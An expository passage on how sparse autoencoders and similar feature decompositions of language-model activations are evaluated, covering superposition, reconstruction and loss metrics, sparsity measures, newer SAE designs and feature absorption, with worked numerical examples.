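# Evaluating learned feature decompositions: reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores

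## What a feature decomposition is, and why its quality must be inferred

A feature decomposition expresses the internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary, in the hope that each component stands for one thing that a person can name. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the internal states of a larger one from a handful of active units. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a network. Researchers have proposed many SAE variants, usually with scores meant to show an improvement over earlier ones. They disagree about whether such scores show that an SAE has found anything real in the network.

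### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, a vector called the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has 512 numbers per token in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. The network under study, here Pythia, is called the subject model.

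The obvious way to read an activation is one number at a time. There is good reason to try this in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside each transformer layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. This gives the individual numbers a special status, and researchers call them neurons. The residual stream's coordinates have no such status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could multiply them by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that come next, and have an identical model.

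Even a model's actual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a high value on one doesn't show which of several unrelated things is present.

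### The superposition hypothesis

The usual explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis a network represents more properties of its input than its activation has dimensions. Each property, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active on any one token. In symbols, an activation x with n numbers is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero.

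Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because an active feature also produces a small signal along the directions of others. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

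The pentagon arrangement works only if features that are not neighbours are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 alone is active with strength 1, the activation measures 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the two directions further away. A threshold that discards small and negative readings then correctly leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along direction 2, with length 0.62. The resulting activation is identical to one in which feature 2 alone is active at 0.62.

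Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample with one neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common features that never occur together, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2 (about 0.69), so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Interpretable components found by dictionary methods do not prove superposition either, since Barez and colleagues note that these methods can find such components where there is no superposition.

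The assumption that a feature is a single direction, which is built into SAEs, is also open to question. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a basic disagreement with the toy models, and Barez and colleagues list several later findings of features that do not fit on one line. They conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings.

### The sparse autoencoder

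If activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, it should be possible to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. This is dictionary learning, a problem that neuroscience and signal processing took up decades before language models. An SAE approaches it with two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

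z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and SAE training sets all four. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is one latent, which is active when the entry is above zero. The size of the entry is the latent activation, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *DECODE* (2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 latents as the typical range, which is too many to inspect by hand.

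In its standard form, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where m now counts latents. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and it rewards accuracy. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent activations and so rewards explaining each activation with little total activity. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. What researchers really want is a small number of active latents, but a plain count does not change when a latent activation moves slightly, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The sum of the sizes stands in for the count. Several newer designs drop the L1 penalty and fix the number of active latents directly.

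An SAE could lower its L1 penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking its latent activations and lengthening the matching directions. A latent activation of 0.4 on a direction of length 10 contributes exactly as much to x̂ as an activation of 4 on the same direction scaled to length 1, but it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Designers usually prevent this by holding every column of D at length 1.

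An older dictionary method would run a new search for the best z for each activation. An SAE computes z in a single pass, which takes less compute and makes it practical to process billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because a powerful search might recover features from an activation that the subject model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary MLP layer and should be about as strong as one.

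Researchers judge several other decompositions by the same measures, often as points of comparison:

- A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP, from that component's input.
- Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the activations' variance each one accounts for.
- Independent component analysis looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent of one another.
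- The neuron basis is the activation left as it is, with each coordinate treated as a component.

### Latents and features

Much of the literature uses "feature" for two different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "network features", the unknown directions that the subject model uses, from "dictionary features", the directions that the SAE learns. Others use "feature" alone for the SAE's units. *Position* (2025), for instance, defines an "interpretable feature" as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. The distinction matters because the evaluation is testing whether the SAE's units match anything in the subject model. Here, "latent" means a unit of the SAE, and "feature" means a property that the subject model represents.

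It is also unclear what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad. The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow, since a network might rely on a chemical regularity that nobody has noticed yet. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues tie the term to human concepts, but also require that a structure in the model predict the concept and that changing this structure change the model's behaviour accordingly.

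### Why quality has to be inferred

No one has a list of the true features of a large language model, so no one can check an SAE against it. SAE training rests on the premise that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will lead to the true directions, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The pentagon shows how that premise could fail. Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together, and the SAE's decoder already holds all five correct directions. The SAE can rebuild the activation perfectly either with latents 1 and 3, for an L1 sum of 2, or with latent 2 alone, for a sum of 0.62. The training loss is lower for latent 2 alone, although feature 2 is not active.

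Identifiability is the question of whether the data and the objective determine one decomposition or allow several. Classical results guarantee a unique decomposition when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think this condition probably fails inside large language models, and they advise researchers to present an SAE as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

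A separate worry is that an SAE's latents could pick out regularities in the text that play no part in the subject model's computation. This could happen because an SAE is trained only on activations, which reflect the text that produced them. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility, so they also checked how the model's predictions changed when they switched off individual latents.

They wanted a single number to guide their work, like the test loss in ordinary machine learning, but did not find one. They first tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together. This measure did not generally track either sparsity or their own sense of which latents were interpretable. SAEs with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than much sparser ones. They relied instead on reconstruction loss, manual inspection, counts of how often latents fire, and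 toy models with known features.

Later work has settled on similar proxies, of which three kinds matter most. Reconstruction measures, such as explained variance, show how much of the activation the SAE preserves. Sparsity measures show how many latents it uses to do so. The main one is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Description scores show how well a short description of a latent can be used to predict where it is active. One language model, the explainer, writes the description from examples, and another, the scorer, makes the predictions.

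### What "held out" means

All three families of metrics depend on data that some part of the process has not seen, but which part differs between them. For reconstruction and sparsity, the held-out data is text that was not used to train the SAE. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents might fit peculiarities of its training activations, and testing it on new text shows whether the fit carries over.

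For description scores, held-out examples are ones the explainer has not seen. Otherwise, an explainer could score well by listing the passages it was shown. *C²R* (2026) follows a typical procedure in which the explainer saw 15 samples for each of 128 latents, and a separate language model then had to predict whether the latent would activate on 15 others. An example can be new to the explainer and still come from text that the SAE trained on. Even examples that are new to both can be the same kind of text as the SAE's training data. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took most of their examples from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, because it matched what the SAEs had trained on. A good score on such examples is evidence about that kind of text.

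### Reliability, validity and discrimination

A proxy can fail in more than one way, and evidence that rules out one failure may have no bearing on another.

A measure is reliable if the same SAE gets nearly the same score when only an arbitrary choice changes, such as the random seed or the particular examples drawn. Changing the type of text may not be arbitrary, because, as van der Ben and colleagues point out, a latent that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specific to one of them. That would not explain a difference between two draws from the same collection. They set out to test only reliability, which they treat as a precondition for any claim that the scores capture interpretability.

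A measure is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. Getting the same result every time doesn't establish this. The sum of the constants in an SAE's encoder, for example, is the same every time and differs between SAEs, but nobody would use it to measure quality. The most direct test of validity is to build artificial activations from a known list of directions, train SAEs on them, and see whether the measure rises with the share of directions that each SAE recovers. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses this test for several measures but cannot extend it to description scores, because artificial activations don't come from text and so give an explainer nothing to describe. Evidence on whether description scores are valid therefore has to be more indirect.

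Discrimination is whether the measure can distinguish a better SAE from a worse one. It depends on both the size of the real difference and the noise. If scores from repeated runs on one SAE vary by 0.02, a gap of 0.10 between two SAEs is easy to see, but a gap of 0.01 is not. Chanin therefore tests measures on two sets of SAEs, one with deliberately large differences in design and sparsity and one in which a single setting varies. The second set is the harder test and is closer to ordinary research, where researchers typically change the penalty or activation function of an earlier design and cite a small gain in scores as evidence of improvement.

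## Reconstruction error: how much of the activation is kept

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ almost never equals the activation x exactly. Researchers measure the difference either by comparing the two vectors directly or by replacing x with x̂ in the subject model, running the remaining layers, and seeing how much the model's predictions change.

### Squared error and what to divide it by

The basic measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. If x = (3, 4) and x̂ = (3, 2), the squared error is 4. Whether 4 is large depends on how long the activations usually are. The LessWrong post *Normalizing sparse autoencoders* shows that their typical length changes from layer to layer in GPT-2 small, LLaMA-2 and Gemma, so raw errors from different layers or models are not comparable.

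The usual remedy is to divide by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from the mean activation μ:

normalised error = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

explained variance = 1 − normalised error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, normalise in this way. A method that ignores its input and always outputs μ has a normalised error of 1 and an explained variance of 0. For a transcoder, the component's output replaces x, as in the loss defined in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*.

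Some researchers divide by the length of the activation instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose an activation is a single number, 9 or 11 with equal chance, and a decomposition always outputs 10. The squared error is always 1 and the average squared length is (81 + 121)/2 = 101, so only about 1% of the squared length is left unexplained. But the variance is also 1, so the explained variance is zero. Zero is the more sensible result, because the output is the same whichever value occurred. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the length of the error by the length of the activation without squaring either, which gives about 10% unexplained in this example. The formulas differ most when all activations share a large constant part, which an SAE can supply from the constant c in its decoder without using any latents.

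Explained variance also depends on whether one averages over tokens before or after dividing the squared error by the squared distance from the mean. Suppose two tokens have squared distances of 1 and 100, and squared errors of 0.5 and 10. Adding first leaves 10.5/101 unexplained, so the explained variance is about 90%. Dividing first leaves 50% and 10% unexplained, which average to 30%, so the explained variance is 70%. The second method gives more weight to tokens near the mean, and its result is not a fraction of the variance in the ordinary sense. Researchers have used the same name for both.

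Cosine similarity measures only whether x and x̂ point the same way:

cosine similarity = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the activation and its reconstruction point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. If x = (3, 4) and x̂ = (1.5, 2), the cosine similarity is 1, although the squared error is a quarter of the squared length of x. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, and cosine similarity does not measure this difference in length. The L1 penalty pushes latent activations towards zero, but reconstructions can also be too short in designs that avoid the penalty. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. A constant component shared by the activations also raises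 cosine similarity. If the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the constant guess (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both.

### Outlier tokens

A few tokens, commonly including the first token of a text, can have activations far longer than all the others. Because the error is squared, a token whose activation is 100 times longer can count 10,000 times as much.

Two decompositions can have almost the same explained variance even when only one of them would be of any use for studying ordinary text. Suppose a passage has 128 tokens. The activations of the last 127 scatter around a common centre, each at a distance of 1 from it, while the first token's activation lies 100 away. The squared distances from the overall mean add up to about 10,050. One decomposition rebuilds the first activation perfectly but outputs the centre for every other token, so its output is the same for all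 127 ordinary tokens. Its total squared error is 127 and its explained variance is 98.7%. A second decomposition rebuilds those 127 activations perfectly and misses the first by 10. Its total squared error is 100 and its explained variance is 99.0%.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, leaves out the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, partly because some SAEs were never trained on them. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they compute the error. This gives each token a similar weight, but the score then doesn't measure how well the SAE would reproduce differences in length.

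Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text, even after the first token. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of each 1,024-token passage because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, and Karvonen and colleagues measured reconstruction on 128-token passages, so their figures may be better than the same SAEs would achieve late in a long document.

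### Inserting the reconstruction into the model

Squared error weights all directions equally, but the later layers of the subject model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. To account for this, researchers replace x with x̂ at the chosen layer, run the rest of the model as usual, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

One comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.1, the geometric mean of p falls by about 10%, from 0.050 to 0.045.

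The other uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole list of next-token probabilities. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability after the replacement, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t))

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can change the model's next-token probabilities. The KL divergence between the original and new probabilities is zero only if they are identical. Suppose the model originally gives 0.5 to the correct token and 0.4 and 0.1 to two wrong ones, and the replacement swaps the last two probabilities. The loss on this token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

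Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL divergence for this reason. A reader of the post was less sure, arguing that changes among the wrong tokens might be noise that nobody needs to explain, whereas a lower probability for the correct token probably means the reconstruction has lost something interesting. The reader conceded that one might also want to understand cases where the model is confidently wrong, for which the loss is not very informative.

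### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.1 in the loss is hard to judge in isolation, so researchers usually put it on a scale. One end is the original model. The other is an ablation, in which they replace the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with reconstruction) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.1 with the SAE's reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros, the reconstruction avoids 6.9 of the 7.0 that zeroing adds to the loss, so the SAE scores 98.6%. Another reasonable ablation is to insert the mean activation. If that gives a loss of 5.0, the same SAE scores 1.9/2.0, or 95%. The difference is larger for a bad SAE. One that raised the loss to 4.0 would score 86% with zero ablation and 50% with mean ablation.

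The zero baseline is especially lenient in the residual stream. Setting that vector to zero deletes nearly everything the model has computed so far, and Gao and colleagues object that this raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Setting one MLP's output to zero deletes much less. If that raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, an SAE that raised it to 3.1 would recover just 50% of the increase. Scores from different parts of a model are therefore hard to compare, even when they use the same formula.

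Zero ablation is still common, and both SAEBench and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use it as the baseline. *Tokenized SAEs* divides the rise in loss by the original loss instead of using ablation, which gives 0.1/3.0, or 3.3%, in the example above. This percentage doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline, but it still doesn't show how much capability the model has lost.

### Converting the loss into compute

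Gao and colleagues proposed a more meaningful scale. They find how much pretraining compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss as the subject model with the SAE inserted, and divide that by the compute used to train the subject model. This requires a scaling curve, which shows the loss that ordinary models of the same family reach with different amounts of training compute. If the loss falls by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 leaves the equivalent of 10% of the compute, and one that raises it by 0.1 leaves about 32%.

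*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on the zero-ablation scale, where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the original loss. A high loss-recovered score therefore does not imply near-perfect fidelity. Returns to compute diminish as models grow, so a fixed rise in loss corresponds to a larger share of the compute in a larger model.

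*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still relied on the old GPT-4 figure to describe how much performance SAEs lose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more recent losses for nine open models. It compares a standard SAE with a variant in which the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, bypasses the SAE and is added back afterwards.

| Subject model | Original loss | Rise with standard SAE | Rise with bypass |
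|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The same compute comparison can be made roughly with the Pythia models. With the standard SAE inserted, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The SAE therefore makes Pythia-6.9B perform about as well as a model trained with a fifth of its compute. This is a crude estimate from a single training seed and 256 text sequences, and Pythia-6.9B has the largest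 rise in loss in the table. But it suggests that large drops in effective compute are not unique to GPT-4.

In the Qwen row, exempting the SAE from reconstructing one direction cuts the rise in loss by 44%, compared with 11% or less for every other model. A large part of the rise in loss from the standard SAE on Qwen therefore comes from how it handles a single dominant direction, and a comparison between SAEs on that model could depend largely on how each one handles it.

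The rise in loss also depends on how much the later layers are affected by an imperfect input. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) kept Gemma Scope SAEs fixed and fine-tuned the language model around them, using small trainable additions to its weights. This reduced the rise in loss by 30% to 55%. The improvement came entirely from changes to the model, so the network under study was no longer quite the original one.

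Direct and functional measures usually agree. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and made their SAEs larger, the rise in loss followed the squared error in a smooth power law. This relationship could fail when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also fails for end-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's final predictions instead of on the activation alone. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that these SAEs generally have a large squared error and a small KL divergence. Such an SAE might preserve the model's behaviour while changing the computation that produces it.

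### Is the error just noise?

Reconstruction error can do more damage to a model than random noise of the same size. Gurnee tested this on SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. The experiment replaced each activation x with either its reconstruction x̂ or a random point at the same distance from x. The reconstruction produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random point did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

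The SAE's reconstructions were too short, which could explain the effect, but correcting their length did not remove it in the residual stream. Errors at neighbouring tokens might also reinforce each other in a way that independent random errors do not, so Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token in each of 16,000 passages. The SAE reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage at that token as a random one. Gurnee also compared SAE reconstructions with 500 random replacements for each of several individual tokens. Some were about as harmful as a typical random replacement, and others were far worse. Rare tokens were no more affected than common ones.

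Readers of the post suspected that random error was a poor baseline. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token, so a random error has on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any particular direction. It would therefore have little effect on later layers that use a limited set of directions. An error that leaves out a real feature, or gets its strength wrong, changes a direction that those layers do use. If so, the large KL divergence might even be a good sign, since it would mean that the SAE's directions are ones the model uses. Gurnee thought this could be part of the explanation but pointed out that it predicts a consistently large effect, whereas the measured effect varied from token to token.

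Lee and Heimersheim then built a more realistic baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. They used the difference between two artificial activations as the direction of the random error. (An earlier method moved each activation towards another one, but this also does damage by subtracting part of the original activation.) The SAE errors no longer looked unusual against the new baseline. At layer 6, SAE errors and random errors gave nearly the same KL divergence, even for SAEs with quite different values of L0, though the agreement was less close at some other layers. Using differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results.

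This reply explains most of the mystery, but the errors are still harmful. It changes what SAE errors are compared with, while the KL divergence of the reconstruction stays the same. SAE errors are about as damaging as other changes of the same size that follow the natural variation of the activations. They are still much more damaging than noise of the same size spread evenly over all directions, and squared error does not distinguish them from such noise.

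### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error x − x̂ can be predicted from x with a linear map, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix plus a constant. Suppose an SAE has no latent for some feature and therefore always leaves out the part of the activation along that feature's direction. A matrix can extract that part from x, so a linear map predicts the error exactly. This is no longer possible if the SAE leaves the feature out only when the feature is weak, because no single matrix fits both cases.

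The experiments used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations, of which 150,000 were for fitting the linear maps and the rest for testing them. Depending on the SAE, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. The maps did more than correct for reconstructions that were too short. Such shrinkage alone would give the predicted error a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but the measured similarity was only about 0.5.

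The map splits the error into a linear part, which it predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the SAEs became wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. The linear part may contain features that a larger SAE would eventually learn, while the nonlinear part mostly does not. If so, adding latents will not drive the error to zero. Gao and colleagues had already found that their scaling curves fitted better with a constant term for error that would remain however large the SAE became. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs cannot represent.

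Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation on a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size. They trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part's SAE also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest. An SAE could still explain some of the nonlinear part, so it is hard to argue that this part contains no features.

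Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's loss, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A stronger search for the best latent activations, with the decoder fixed, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the error. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the ones that a large SAE also reconstructed badly.

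A later experiment suggests that SAE errors may contain partly formed features. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause comes between them. Removing the SAE errors from the residual stream completely destroyed the model's performance on the task, and then restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers completely undid the damage. The proposed explanation is that some features form over several layers, so an SAE at an early layer leaves the unfinished version in its error, while an SAE at a later layer has a latent for the finished feature. The researchers tried to test this with a crosscoder, a type of SAE that covers several layers at once, but got stuck at the training stage.

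## Sparsity, and what it costs in reconstruction

An SAE can reconstruct an activation very accurately if it uses enough latents on every token, but a list of a thousand active latents is no easier to read than the activation itself. Researchers therefore report the reconstruction score together with the number of latents active per token.

### Counting active latents

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so an SAE with 2, 3 and 7 active latents on three tokens has an L0 of 4. L0 also equals the sum of the latents' densities, where a latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 therefore has an average density of about 0.4%.

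The average can hide a very uneven distribution of activity across latents. An SAE with 50 latents active on every token, and thousands that are never active, has an L0 of 50, but it is a dense code with 50 numbers. Milder cases occur in practice. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a latent that was active on 20% of their test tokens. Its direction was close to the first principal component of the activations, and they found no meaning in the tokens that activated it.

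Dead latents, at the other extreme, are never active. No finite sample can prove that a latent is dead, so researchers set a cutoff. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses 32 training steps, or about 33,000 activations at its batch size. A latent for something that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would usually count as dead under the second cutoff, although it would be active about 100 times in 10 million tokens.

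Latents can die because an inactive latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. If its input to the ReLU is negative on every token, that loss cannot revive it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigates another cause, unusually large values in some coordinates of the activation. Dead latents reduce the effective size of the dictionary, so an SAE with 65,536 latents, half of them dead, is in effect an SAE with 32,768. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents with the highest inputs to reconstruct the error x − x̂ left by the live ones. Gao and colleagues found that this eliminated almost all dead latents by the end of training. The remedy works more slowly in very sparse SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied SAEs to a weather forecasting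 network and found that the sparsest ones took much longer to lose their dead latents, and some never used their whole dictionary.

### How SAEs set their sparsity

The L1 penalty adds up activation sizes, so it can rank activations differently from L0. One latent at 10 gets a larger L1 penalty than five latents at 1, even though its L0 is lower.

The penalty also makes active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation has strength a along one direction of length 1, and the SAE has a latent with exactly that direction. Training then minimises

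(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 4 becomes 3.5 and a strength of 1 becomes 0.5. The SAE has found the right direction and still underestimates its strength, most seriously in relative terms when the feature is weak. Raising λ to get a lower L0 makes the shrinkage worse, so the reconstruction suffers twice.

Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active latents more directly. Suppose an SAE has four latents. Before any rule decides which of them are active, its encoder produces the values (5, 4, 3, 1) for one token and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.2) for another.

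- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. With k = 2 it keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 2 and 1 for the second.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, k times as many as there are tokens. Here it keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. If every threshold were 1.5, it would also keep 5, 4, 3 and 2.

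BatchTopK lets an SAE use more latents on complicated tokens, but it also makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. Barez and colleagues explain that a single threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule after training, which removes this dependence.

A JumpReLU SAE still needs a penalty to keep its thresholds high enough. The loss given in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. This count has no gradient, so Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used straight-through estimators in *Jumping Ahead*, which substitute an artificial gradient during training. The penalty for an active latent is the same whether its activation is 2 or 20, so it does not cause shrinkage.

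### Reading a reconstruction–sparsity curve

To compare two SAE designs, researchers train several SAEs of each design with different values of k or λ. They plot each SAE with L0 on the horizontal axis and a reconstruction measure on the vertical axis, then join the points for each design into a curve.

One SAE dominates another if it is at least as good on both sparsity and reconstruction and better on one of them. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 40 and explains 80% of the variance, B has 60 and 85%, and C has 65 and 83%. B dominates C because it explains more variance with fewer active latents. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since B explains more variance but uses more active latents. The Pareto frontier is the set of SAEs that no other SAE dominates.

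The comparison is fair only if the dictionaries are the same size, because a larger dictionary lowers the error even when L0 stays fixed. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured this with TopK SAEs on embeddings of astronomy abstracts. With k = 16, the normalised error was proportional to n^(−0.12), where n is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 8%, and a sixteenfold increase cuts it by about 28%.

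A comparison at a single L0 can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly, with BatchTopK best and the standard ReLU SAE worst. Between 100 and 500, most performed about equally well. They recommend training SAEs with L0s from 20 to 200 when testing a new method. The choice of reconstruction measure also affects the comparison. At an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raised the subject model's loss less than other designs with the same squared error.

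### Why fewer latents should mean more interpretable ones

Researchers have often treated a better curve as a sign of better latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, tested its design only on reconstruction and sparsity, and inferred from its similarity to TopK that the latents would be about as interpretable. The inference from sparsity to interpretability depends on several premises:

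- Each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds.
- Of all dictionaries of a given size that reconstruct equally well, the one made of the true directions has the fewest active latents.
- Training finds that dictionary.
- People can understand the features one at a time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call the last of these independent additivity: the explanation of several active latents is their separate explanations put together. Without it, a reader might have to study latents in combination, and 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs.

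The restriction to dictionaries of a given size is essential. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a separate latent for every activation, but it would reveal nothing about what different activations have in common. Even at a fixed size, the true directions are not always the sparsest choice.

### Feature absorption

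Suppose that a general feature, "starts with S", is active alone on 10% of tokens and together with a specific feature, "the word short", on another 5%. The specific feature never occurs alone. Two dictionaries of two latents can both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | General feature alone (10%) | Both features (5%) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | general latent | general and specific latents | 0.20 |
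| Absorbed | general latent | specific latent only | 0.15 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the specific latent's direction is the sum of both feature directions, and the encoder switches the general latent off whenever the specific feature is present. The general latent now represents "starts with S, except in the word 'short'". The absorbed dictionary still gives the same reconstruction as the correct one, with a lower L0.

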